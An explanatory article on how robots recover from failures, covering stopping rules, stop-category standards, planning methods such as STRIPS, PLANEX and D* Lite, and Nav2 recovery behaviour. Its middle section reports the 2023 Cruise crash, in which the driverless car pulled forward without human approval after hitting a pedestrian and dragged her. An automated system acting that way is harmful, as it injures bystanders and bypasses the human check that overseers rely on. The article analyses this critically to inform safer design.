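# How robots recover after a failure: stopping, replanning, learned resets and remote takeover

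## How a robot fails and what recovery involves

Failure recovery in robotics covers what happens from when a robot's action goes wrong until the robot can safely continue or end its task. A robot in a fenced factory cell handles the same part in the same place all day, but a robot in a kitchen, hospital corridor or street encounters things its designers didn't anticipate, and sooner or later it drops something, falls over, gets stuck or runs into someone. Its next action may depend on a fixed rule, a planning program, a trained neural network or a person.

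A failure is an action or task that did not have its intended result, whether or not any part of the robot has broken. For example, a robot arm fails if it is moving a cup from a table to a shelf and the cup slips and rolls behind a box. A failure becomes an incident once it has caused harm, damage, an obstruction or an immediate danger, as when the cup was full and the tea runs towards a power strip. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) score this risk as the chance that a failing robot, its load or the contents of its load will hit a person or object, multiplied by how bad the contact would be. Hot coffee scores worse than iced water with the same chance of a spill. A robot that plans with this score carries the cup on the side away from people, even without a prediction of when its grip will fail.

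### After the cup falls

Recovery is any process that returns a robot, after a failure, to a state from which it can safely continue or end its task. *DiMuRe* (2026), which describes a recovery system for robots that run written task programs, reduces the problem to three decisions: when the robot needs recovery, which available method applies, and whether the outcome lets the task continue. In more detail, the robot or its supervisor has to notice the failure, make the situation safe, work out what has changed, choose a response, carry it out, verify the result, and then resume or give up.

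Many robots fail to detect their own errors. When a robot drops a cup, the evidence is in the camera image and in the fingers, which have closed further than the width of the cup, but a program has to check for it (roboticists call such a program a runtime monitor). Without that check, the arm travels on to the shelf and goes through the motions of setting down a cup it no longer holds. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran 320 trials on a cheap tabletop arm and called this kind of error "state mismatch", meaning that the robot's actions assume a scene that no longer exists. They found it in 52 of the 53 failed trials of ACT, a network trained purely to imitate demonstrations, and in 16 of the 35 failed trials of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements).

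The robot next needs to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without adding danger. For an automated vehicle, this is a stable stop called the minimal risk condition. For the arm, holding still is usually enough, but if it immediately starts groping for the cup, it may knock the cup off the table. Cutting the power may not be safe. When Nguyen and colleagues shut down the shoulder joint of a simulated arm, the arm came down on the table, so a designer has to know whether brakes will hold the joints before treating "off" as a safe state.

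Besides finding the cup, the robot has to work out what else has changed. The cup now lies on its side, the box blocks the way, the handle may have cracked, and the position in the robot's memory is out of date. If the robot skips this step, its hand closes on the empty spot where the cup used to stand. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, tested how well a robot copes with outdated memory by hiding sandwich ingredients under coloured lids. The system chose the right sub-task 12 times out of 12 when the ingredients stayed put, and 9 times out of 12 after the experimenters secretly swapped them. The numbers are small, but the system made these errors despite having an explicit mechanism for correcting its records.

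The right response depends on what the robot has found. If a passing hand blocks the camera, waiting is enough. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) built a system that always pauses first, then shifts the arm slightly at random, then restarts the attempt from a new starting position. These steps would not retrieve a cup from behind a box. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) grades failures by what recovery demands, from changing the grasp, through restoring the object, to clearing the surroundings, and the cup would need the last and hardest of these. An arm that doesn't choose a response to suit the failure just repeats its last movement. Yu and Qiu recorded such loops, in which the arm made no progress, in 171 of the 181 failed trials across the four networks they tested.

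When the CarryOn system judges that a robot has dropped an object, for example, it suspends the network that was doing the task and moves the arm to a position with a clear view. It locates the object again, computes possible grasps, tries one and lifts. Then it measures the gap between the gripper's fingers, because too small a gap means the gripper is empty. It carries the object close to the destination and measures the gap again before letting the network resume. If the retrieval or the second check fails, it marks the attempt as failed, tries to back the arm off and opens the gripper.

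Wang and colleagues tried this on a real arm by taking the object out of its grip and putting it down elsewhere. The network alone completed the task in 3 of 20 runs. The basic recovery skill raised that to 9, and a revised skill raised it to 18. The revised skill grasped two centimetres lower, allowed up to three attempts and looked at the scene again. Because these changes were all tested together, the experiment does not show which of them improved the result.

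A robot arm that never checks its results may record a cup as shelved when the cup is still lying on the table. Without a rule for giving up, an arm may also keep trying until someone shuts it off. *DiMuRe* limits these attempts by setting a fixed total of physical steps in advance for both the original task and recovery.

### Broken parts, wrong beliefs and missed actions

The cup could have fallen for different reasons. The hardware may have broken, for example if a finger motor lost strength. If the motor was working, the robot's internal record of the world, which roboticists call its belief, may have been wrong. It may have recorded the cup as empty when it was full, or as two centimetres to the left of where it stood. Even if the hardware and belief were both fine, the action may have failed because the glaze was wet.

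The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A second try often fixes a miss, but it doesn't correct a wrong belief, which requires a fresh look, and it may make a failing motor worse. Yet all three can look the same on camera, with a cup lying on a table. Timing is also an unreliable clue. In the list of faults that Nguyen and colleagues built into their simulator, a joint locks instantly, but a grip weakens or a sensor drifts gradually, and for a long time a weakening grip looks like a series of chance misses.

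Researchers who study human error similarly distinguish between slips (the right plan, badly executed), lapses (a forgotten step) and mistakes (the wrong plan). *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) applied these categories to videos of a robot picking and placing objects, and had viewers bet money on whether the robot would succeed next time. Mistakes reduced the robot's perceived reliability the least. After any type of failure, viewers treated the robot as reliable again if it succeeded in the end.

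How often each kind of failure occurs depends heavily on the task. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) sorts 4,772 failures from a wide range of robot test suites. The most common failure was losing hold of the object in one large suite and failing to make the necessary contact in another. The share of failures with a "cognitive" root cause, roughly a fault in understanding rather than movement, was under 8% in ten suites and between 28% and 38% in three others. A recovery method that works well in one suite may therefore be largely untested on the failures that occur in another.

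### Why the state after a failure is unfamiliar

A policy is a rule, now usually a trained neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers often train the network by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce their movements. People demonstrating how to shelve a cup rarely drop it, so the recordings contain few examples of a cup that has fallen behind a box.

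Errors widen the gap between the robot's situation and its training data, which leads to further errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The camera image differs from the training images, so the network's next movement is less accurate, and the scene drifts further from anything in the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this mismatch by its standard name, covariate shift, and describes how the errors compound as the robot enters less familiar states. A network can therefore match its demonstrators almost perfectly on recorded data and still do badly once its own errors change the situations it has to handle.

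Even a mild disturbance can make a robot fail most of the time. In a simulated test, Wang and colleagues moved an object 12 centimetres just after a vision-language-action model had grasped it. The goal stayed the same, but the model completed only 26 of 200 attempts. Santhanam and colleagues point out that designers typically define learned policies without any explicit strategy for abnormal cases, so there is usually no second mechanism to fall back on.

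### What the robot can undo

A robot can undo some failures through its own actions, but not all of them. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines this distinction formally. It treats each possible arrangement of robot and objects as a state, with arrows between states for the changes the robot's actions can cause. In a fully reversible world, the robot can get from any state to any other, meaning that for each pair some policy has a nonzero probability of making the trip. A real table is not fully reversible, because the arm cannot bring back a cup it has pushed over the edge. The paper calls a state reversible if it belongs to the same connected region as the states in which the task starts, and irreversible otherwise.

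Whether a state is reversible depends on the robot. A person can pick the cup off the floor in two seconds, and a longer arm might manage it too. The cup behind the box is in a reversible state only for an arm that can shift the box.

Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so a recording of the run contains at most one point of no return. A person can find it by checking the middle of the recording, discarding the half that cannot contain the point, and repeating. This takes about log₂ T checks for a run of T steps, or about ten for a run of a thousand steps.

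A dead end is a state from which no available action leads back to the goal. An irreversible state is not always a dead end. Tea can't be unpoured, for example, but pouring it may be exactly what the user wanted. A smashed cup is a dead end if the task was to shelve that particular cup, but not if any cup will do. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) analyses a standard planning test problem about planetary rovers that contains a dead end. A soil sample is available only once, so if a rover that cannot reach the lander picks it up, no later action can complete the mission. A robot has to avoid dead ends because the only ways out are outside help and a different goal.

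### How often robots fail in the field, and who repairs them

The classic figures on robot failure come from field robots in the early 2000s. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, pooled ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles used in military trials and in search and rescue, including the World Trade Center response. The average time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, followed 15 robots over three years and found an average of 24 hours between failures, with the robots fit for use only 54% of the time. They added that the intervals varied too widely for the averages to predict anything about the next failure. People had to make the repairs. According to Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, crews could fix about two thirds of the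 failures in one data set on the spot, and in another study 94% of failures halted the task until someone repaired the robot.

*AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking robot for industrial inspection that needed 25 human interventions, 12 of them minor. The other 13 came to about one per hour of mission time. They were 78 hours apart on average, which makes the robot look more reliable than older ones, but that average covers about six weeks of calendar time, and the robot spent only 13 hours on missions. The fixes were mostly routine, such as telling the robot where it was or restarting its navigation, its camera driver or all of its software.

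*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that practised manipulation tasks for most of a working day. The operators logged 30 faults on 22 of the robots, 19 of them in computing or networks and 9 in hardware. The rate of one fault per 22 robot-hours is close to the figure from 2004, although indoor robots under constant supervision are hardly comparable to vehicles in rubble. The time lost differed more from the 2004 figure, at 1.3% of the robots' hours. The fault count excludes ordinary failed attempts at the task, which operators handled separately by resetting the scene and labelling each attempt a success or a failure.

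"Robot wrangler" is now a job title for people who set up, watch over and troubleshoot robots in places such as hospitals, museums and warehouses. Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) study these workers in *Designing for Robot Wranglers*. Bystanders also do some of this work. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) collects observations of passers-by who cleared snow in front of delivery robots or pushed one that was stuck.

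### Five answers and three questions

With the cup behind the box and the arm at rest, there are five serious proposals for what should happen next.

- The arm stays stopped until a person has checked the scene and deliberately restarted it.
- A planner computes a new sequence of actions from the present state, such as moving the box aside and then grasping the cup.
- A learned policy takes over and brings the arm and the cup back to a state from which the task can continue or start again.
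- A remote person looks through the robot's cameras and either advises it or moves the arm directly.
- The robot tries several of these in order, beginning with the automatic ones and calling a person last.

Supporters of the different recovery methods disagree about three things. The first is whether the robot can tell what went wrong. Replanning depends on an accurate picture of the scene, while stopping requires little more than detecting that something is wrong. The second is whether human help can arrive in time. A car stalled on a level crossing needs help much sooner than a robot arm beside a table, which can wait an hour. The third is how far to trust reported recovery rates. The revised CarryOn skill succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, which is impressive, but the experimenters chose the disturbance and used the same kind every time.

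## Stop and wait until a person has checked

The simplest of the five answers is to keep the robot stopped until a person has looked at the scene and deliberately restarted it. Machine-safety engineers have designed factory equipment this way for decades. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) argues for much the same rule for road vehicles after a crash.

The argument for waiting is that a robot has little reliable information just after an incident. Objects have moved, the impact may have knocked a sensor out of alignment, and a person may be lying out of the cameras' view. If the robot plans its next move from faulty information, the move may be wrong too. Staying still avoids this problem. A needless stop wastes time, but that is less serious than injuring someone a second time with a wrong movement.

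### Stop categories and the safety reset

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

- In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power to the motors at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the machine under control, and the system cuts their power once it is at rest.
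- In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the machine under control and keep their power afterwards, so they can hold it in position.

Category 0 depends least on working electronics, but a fast, heavy arm may leave its planned path when its motors go dead.

A person triggers an emergency stop, normally with a red button. ISO 13850, the standard for this function, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, which both end with the motors unpowered. A protective stop usually happens automatically, for example when someone opens the gate of a robot's cell. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), also allows protective stops that leave the motors powered, provided a safety-rated function monitors whether the robot stays still.

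Restarting a robot after an emergency stop takes two separate human acts. The stop remains in force until someone releases the button by hand, and under ISO 13850 this reset must not itself start the machine. The operator then has to give a separate start command. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, places the reset control outside the danger zone, at a spot with a good view into it. If shutting a cell's gate were enough to restart the robot, a colleague who shut it while a technician was inside freeing a jammed part could cause the arm to hit the technician. With a separate reset, the colleague has to stand where the technician is visible and then act twice before anything moves.

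These standards allow a robot to restart without a person's check after some protective stops. A robot that shares its workspace with people may stop when a worker steps in and resume by itself when the worker leaves, as long as its safety sensors cover the shared area. Nothing has failed in that case, and the sensors can confirm that the area is empty, which they often can't do after a collision.

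### The minimal risk condition

A robot arm in a cell can usually stop where it is, but a car that does so may end up in the middle of a junction. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, therefore defines the minimal risk condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the condition similarly, requiring the vehicle to reach a standstill "in the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. The vehicle may have to drive some way to get there.

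Koopman objects that the name "minimal risk condition" implies more safety than the definition requires. The condition need not be the least risky one available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope. A car parked at the kerb meets the definition even if driving there was its most dangerous option.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, limited how much driving a car did after a malfunction according to how well it could still drive. Cruise (2024) published these grades in a filing to a California regulator, as part of a crash analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A car with a serious malfunction could still pull over to the side of the road. A car that had lost part of its main driving system would slow gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and one that had lost all of it would stop quickly in its lane. But the grades were based on malfunctions, so a car whose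 equipment worked but which had misread its surroundings could still count as fully fit to drive.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off from a red light and were crossing a San Francisco junction side by side. A pedestrian was on the far crosswalk, walking against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

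The Cruise car had been tracking her for about half a minute. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan then showed a possible collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

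She landed about 21 feet (6.5 metres) from the point where the Cruise car hit her 0.78 seconds later. Exponent calculated that a brake command sent when she landed would have just avoided contact, but judged that a reasonable human driver probably could not have reacted in time. The Cruise car sent its brake command half a second too late. The table gives Koopman's reconstruction of what happened next.

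| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull forward with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
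| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers a fault response, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The car wrongly registered a side impact because, just before contact, its laser scanners detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The collision software located impacts using the object's last tracked position, so it placed her beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so it drove on.

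A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her because the software treated the odd wheel rotation as a car malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had seen a person flung onto the hood and could hear the bumps. Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and asked the staff over the car's communication link not to move the car.

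Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the dragging. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, warns that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an incomplete summary, since a human driver hit her first and fled. Smith also criticises Cruise for blacking out so much of Exponent's analysis, including much of the passage on how the software matched a manoeuvre to a collision. As a result, outsiders can't check whether other kinds of impact would have led to the same movement.

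### The diagnosis and the decision to move

Exponent concluded that the car moved a second time mainly because it wrongly detected a side impact, with a map error as a contributing factor. This suggests that the remedy is better diagnosis, and Cruise updated its software and filed a recall. Koopman is more concerned that the car moved again at all after hitting something. It set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without human approval.

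Either of two changes would have prevented the dragging. The car would have made an emergency stop if its diagnosis had been correct. Even with the false diagnosis, it would have stayed where it was if a rule had barred it from moving until a person answered. Such a rule also protects against false diagnoses that nobody has foreseen.

Stopping and waiting also requires very little of the software. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's system treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. The car therefore pulled over on the assumption that it might have hit a person, but it misjudged where she was. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. Koopman's condition is that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the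 car, is unambiguous.

The wait for a person would have been short, since the remote staff connected within five seconds, but they might not have made the right decision. They had good reason to hold the car, but Cruise based its first severity rating on their description of a "minor collision". Koopman found no sign that they called the emergency services, and a bystander did. Remote staff can misjudge a crash too, but if the rule is to stay put, the car remains stopped when an operator is slow or confused.

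All of this is based on one crash and on reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman advises readers to assume that those reports are as favorable to the company as possible, which if anything strengthens the criticism. The bigger problem is that one crash can't show how often pulling over immediately prevents a second collision, which we would need to know to compare the two rules fairly.

### What regulations require after a collision

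Regulators accept that an automated vehicle should stop after a collision, but they don't always require a person to check it before it drives again. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, already required vehicles to come to a standstill after any detectable collision. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a vehicle in an accident must aim to stop and then to reach a minimal risk condition. It may not resume normal operation until self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe to operate.

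The Cruise crash exposes two weaknesses in that wording. First, it lets the car resume driving after self-checks alone. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car, so a check for faults would probably have cleared it to drive. Second, the rules have the car stop and then manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition, which is roughly what the Cruise car did. A regulator could rightly reply that a place the car reaches by driving over somebody is never the safest possible one, but the car can apply that only if it detects the person.

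For automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* requires a car that detects damage to itself to go directly to the minimal risk condition. The car may leave if a driver takes over manually. This rule is easy to apply in car parks because the cars drive at no more than 30 km/h and a stopped one blocks little traffic.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their vehicles' performance on the road (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the new text as UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) sent it on 30 July to the contracting countries, which can still opt out before it takes effect.

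The regulation's paragraph on behaviour after a collision concerns verifying the driving system's state before the vehicle moves on. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to clarify that an exception applies when the vehicle needs to move before anyone can verify that state. The exception makes sense for a car on railway tracks, but if manufacturers read it broadly, it could also cover a car that is only holding up traffic.

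The drafters have also moved away from the name that Koopman criticises. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new name is more modest, but it doesn't specify where a vehicle may stop. In *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the reporting rules, the engineering association SAE noted that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached the stopped condition in an unsafe place, and didn't define an unsafe place. Without such reports, regulators will find it hard to learn how often stopping causes new problems.

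### Safe mode in spacecraft

Space agencies follow the same rule even when a reply takes hours to arrive. When a spacecraft detects a problem it can't fix, it enters safe mode. It stops its planned activities, switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns to keep its power supply and temperature stable, points an antenna at Earth and waits. Controllers study the data it sends to look for the cause, and bring the systems back step by step.

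New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto, entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flyby. Its main computer had been compressing data while storing new commands, and the overload made the probe switch to its backup computer. Although a message and its reply took about nine hours, controllers had the probe back on its science plan by 7 July. They found nothing broken and traced the problem to the timing of the commands, so a robot that checked only for damaged parts would have missed the cause.

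Long recoveries are tolerable in space partly because they are rare. NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode unexpectedly four times between its arrival at Jupiter in July 2016 and April 2025, or about once every two years. The inspection robot in *AutoInspect* needed help hourly, so it would hardly have worked if each stop had lasted three days.

A coasting spacecraft also has little to run into, so waiting usually just causes a delay. Engineers change the rule when waiting would make the mission fail. For the days around New Horizons' closest approach to Pluto, they put it into an "encounter mode", in which it would recover from a fault and rejoin its timeline without waiting for Earth, because it would have passed Pluto by the time an answer arrived.

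### When there is no harmless way to stop

On Earth, the same difficulty is much more common. A car that stops in live traffic can get hit or block an ambulance. Before the October crash, San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have pushed Cruise towards a design that cleared the lane at once. In December 2025, a blackout left another company's robotaxis stranded across the city.

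A category 0 stop can cause the injury it was meant to prevent when a machine needs power to stay up. A drone with four rotors falls if its motors stop, and hovering drains its battery. If a walking robot's weight is ahead of its supporting foot in mid-step, freezing the joints tips it over and cutting the power makes its legs fold.

Defenders of stopping reply that the robot should first use a short routine, which engineers have designed and tested in advance, to reach a safe state, and then wait. The drone lands, and the walking robot puts its foot down and lowers itself into a crouch. A category 1 stop similarly keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled stop. Such a routine needs far less information than a new plan because it doesn't depend on why the failure happened.

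The Cruise car's pullover was also a prepared routine for reaching a safe state, but such a routine has to suit what has just happened. A car with a failing sensor and a clear road can reasonably drive to the kerb. For a car that has just hit something, Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance, even if it holds up traffic. A blocked lane usually takes minutes to cause harm, whereas the Cruise car caused further harm in seven seconds. If standing still is itself the immediate danger, as when a train is coming, the car has to move using the information it already has.

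A drone can wait for a person to check only while its battery lasts, and a walking robot only once it is stable. A drone that lands without seeing the ground can also hit someone, so even the simplest stopping routine may need a working view of the ground. Stopping therefore works best where the robot can stay put safely for longer than a person takes to respond. A car in a traffic lane may be safe for only a minute or two.

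## Compute a new plan and carry on

A robot that waits for help is often safe, but it makes no progress on its task. Researchers in automated planning, the study of how computers can work out sequences of actions, argue that it could often carry on by itself. Planning software needs the present state, a list of possible actions and a goal. If the robot has accurate information about where things are and what its actions do, it can plan from the state it is in after a failure, even if its designers didn't foresee that state.

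A complete planner, given enough time, finds a way to the goal whenever its model contains one, even if no engineer thought of it. A person can also read the plan before the robot moves, which is hardly possible with a neural network that outputs joint movements.

Simple tests show how much a robot loses by not adapting. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026) describes simulations in which a robot with wheeled legs is shifted 1.2 metres sideways in the middle of a course.

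Robots that were moved off their route and then held their position never completed the course. Those that planned a way back completed it in 57.1% of runs, about as often as robots that had not been moved (54.0%). *AEROS* (2026) compares two ways of running a task in which an alignment step failed at random 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, roughly as expected if every misalignment ruined the attempt. Replanning after each step succeeded in all 100 trials and took 0.7 extra steps on average.

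### Shakey and the triangle table

Around 1970, Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, pushed boxes between rooms using plans from a program named STRIPS. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold beforehand), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plans and dealt with surprises. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version of this method, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) sets it out in full.

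Replanning after every step would have avoided many problems, but it was too slow. STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-action plan and more than twelve minutes for a seven-action plan. PLANEX therefore searched the existing plan for a point from which the robot could continue.

It stored the plan as a triangle table, with one row and one column for each action. A cell lists the facts that the column's action made true and that still hold when the row's action begins. An extra column holds the facts that were true at the start, and an extra row at the bottom holds the goal. The table is called a triangle because only its lower left half has entries.

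PLANEX can use this table to work out what must be true now for the rest of the plan to succeed. It collects the facts that the remaining actions depend on, except those that these actions will bring about. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a kernel.

Suppose a robot arm plans to push a box aside, grasp the cup behind it and put the cup on a shelf. The plan has these kernels:

| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold now | Actions left |
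|---|---|---|
| Before the push | Hand empty, box within reach, space on the shelf | Push, grasp, place |
| Before the grasp | Hand empty, cup within reach, space on the shelf | Grasp, place |
| Before the placing | Cup in hand, space on the shelf | Place |
| Finished | Cup on the shelf | None |

The top row doesn't require the cup to be within reach, because the push will take care of that.

After every action, PLANEX checks the rows from the bottom up and resumes at the first one whose facts are all true. If the cup slips and lands on the open table, the arm goes back to grasping it. If the cup rolls behind the box again, the arm starts with the push. If someone hands it the cup, it skips to placing it. If someone has put a vase in the only free space on the shelf, no row has all its facts true, and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

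PLANEX could also swap one object or room for another. For example, if Shakey found the door to its destination locked, it might reuse the first part of its plan to go round through a different room.

This method is weak because PLANEX checks the robot's record of the world, which may be wrong. The scan also doesn't limit how many times the robot retries a missed grasp, because the facts the grasp requires still hold after every miss.

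### Repairing the old plan or starting afresh

When no row held, Fikes and colleagues found that a short sequence of actions was usually enough to get back to the old plan. Planning researchers call this plan repair. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that repair isn't guaranteed to be quicker than planning from scratch. In the worst case, the old plan is useless and the planner has to solve the whole problem.

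Nebel and Koehler also showed that "conservative" repair, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can be strictly harder than planning from scratch, because the planner has to find a plan that works and make sure that no other working plan keeps more of the old one.

These results cover the worst case, and repair often does better in practice. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Maria Fox and colleagues in which repair produced new plans faster and with fewer changes than replanning. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports one set of tests in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66%. Fewer changes matter when a person has approved the plan, or is working next to the robot and expects it to follow the original plan.

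Tewari turns this trade-off into a formula. Repair is better than replanning when

c_P − c_R(d) + σn[δ_P − δ_R(d)] > Δ(d)

Here d is the share of the remaining n actions that the failure affects, and c_P and c_R are the effort of computing a new plan and a repair. The δ terms measure how much each option changes the plan per action, σ is the burden on other people of each unit of change, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one. Under Tewari's assumptions, repair is better until the damage passes some level, after which replanning is better. If computing a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep the old plan is that other people depend on it.

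The damage from one failed action depends on how many later actions rely on it. Tewari shows that a randomly chosen failure forces the robot to recheck 1 + R/n actions on average, where n is the number of actions in the plan and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. If a robot lays four places at a table in twelve actions, each relying on the one before, it must recheck 6.5 actions on average. If each place is a separate chain of three actions, the average falls to two. Tewari checked these results numerically on generated cases, so they need testing on robots, where the effort of recovery is much harder to measure.

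In *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) used simulation to compare repairing a robot arm's plan with planning again from scratch. The arm had to find out by touch whether, for example, an object would move or a drawer would open, and what it found often made its plan unworkable. The repair method removed actions that no longer worked and searched for a short sequence of actions leading to the next usable one. If it found none, it tried to reach later actions in turn, and planned from scratch only if those attempts also failed. The other method planned from scratch whenever the arm found something its plan hadn't expected.

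Repair succeeded in 152 of 160 trials and replanning in 145. Nearly all of this difference came from the harder version of emptying containers, where repair succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and replanning in 13. Repair had a clearer advantage in time. In the harder task of sorting movable objects, it took 508 seconds on average and replanning took 903, counting only the trials in which both succeeded. But repair often needed more physical actions, and it was slower in the easier drawer task. The robot could also drop impossible goals, such as moving a mug that wouldn't budge, so some trials counted as successes even though the robot completed only part of the original task.

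Yuan and Holladay demonstrated the method on a real arm without measuring its success rate. *SIMPACT* (2025) reports real-world results for a system in which a vision-language model writes the plans. After a failure, the system copied the new positions of the objects into a simulator and planned again, up to three times. This rescued three of six failed attempts at pivoting an object and both failed attempts at avoiding an obstacle. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the results don't show whether making a new plan worked better than just trying again.

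Sometimes the robot doesn't need a new plan. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first checks whether a newly discovered object affects the remaining steps. For example, a phone on the table matters only if it is lying where the mug should go.

### Updating a route with D* Lite

For a robot driving across a building, plan repair mostly means updating a route. D* Lite, an algorithm that Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev published in 2002, does this without searching the whole map again. It divides the floor into cells and works backwards from the goal, giving each cell s a value g(s), the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal. It also calculates a second value from the neighbouring cells:

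rhs(s) = min [c(s, s′) + g(s′)]

The minimum is over all neighbours s′, and c is the cost of moving to s′. At the goal, rhs is zero. When g and rhs are equal, the cell's value is up to date.

If the robot finds a doorway blocked, the cost of moving through it becomes infinite, and g and rhs now differ in the cells just before it. D* Lite puts these cells in a queue and corrects them, most promising first. Each correction may make g and rhs differ in neighbouring cells, which then join the queue. The algorithm stops once it has found the robot's best route, without correcting the rest of the map.

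The old values can be reused because the search works backwards from the goal. The path cost from the kitchen to the goal stays the same as the robot moves, while the path cost from the robot to the kitchen keeps changing. A blockage near the robot usually affects few cells. A blockage near the goal can change the values of almost the entire map, and the repair may then take longer than a fresh search, as Nebel and Koehler's result would suggest.

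### Behaviour trees and Nav2's recovery sequence

Many robots recover by following alternatives their engineers wrote in advance, instead of computing a new plan. The engineers arrange these alternatives in a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the robot runs through many times a second. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails, while a "fallback" node runs them until one succeeds.

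A tree for the cup could check three conditions in order and act on the first that holds. If the cup is on the shelf, the arm stops. If the cup is in the hand, the arm places it, and if it is within reach, the arm grasps it. If none of these holds, the arm pushes the box aside. This gives almost the same behaviour as PLANEX, because the arm goes back to the grasp as soon as the check for a cup in the hand fails. But the arm can't do anything about a vase on the shelf unless an engineer has written a branch for it.

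Nav2, widely used open-source navigation software for ROS 2 robots, uses a behaviour tree to control the robot. In the default tree, the robot recomputes its route about once a second. If it can't find or follow a route, it clears part of its costmap, a grid that records how risky each spot is, and tries again. If that fails too, it works through a series of recovery steps, trying to navigate again after each one. The default steps, which engineers can reorder, are to clear the whole costmap, spin a quarter turn, wait five seconds and then back up about 30 centimetres.

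| Step | When it helps | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the map | The map still shows a person who has walked away | A real obstacle outside the sensors' view disappears from the map |
| Spin | A forward-facing camera has missed a way out | A long robot, or one with a wide load, swings into someone beside it |
| Wait | A person or trolley is about to move | The robot is blocking a doorway or fire exit |
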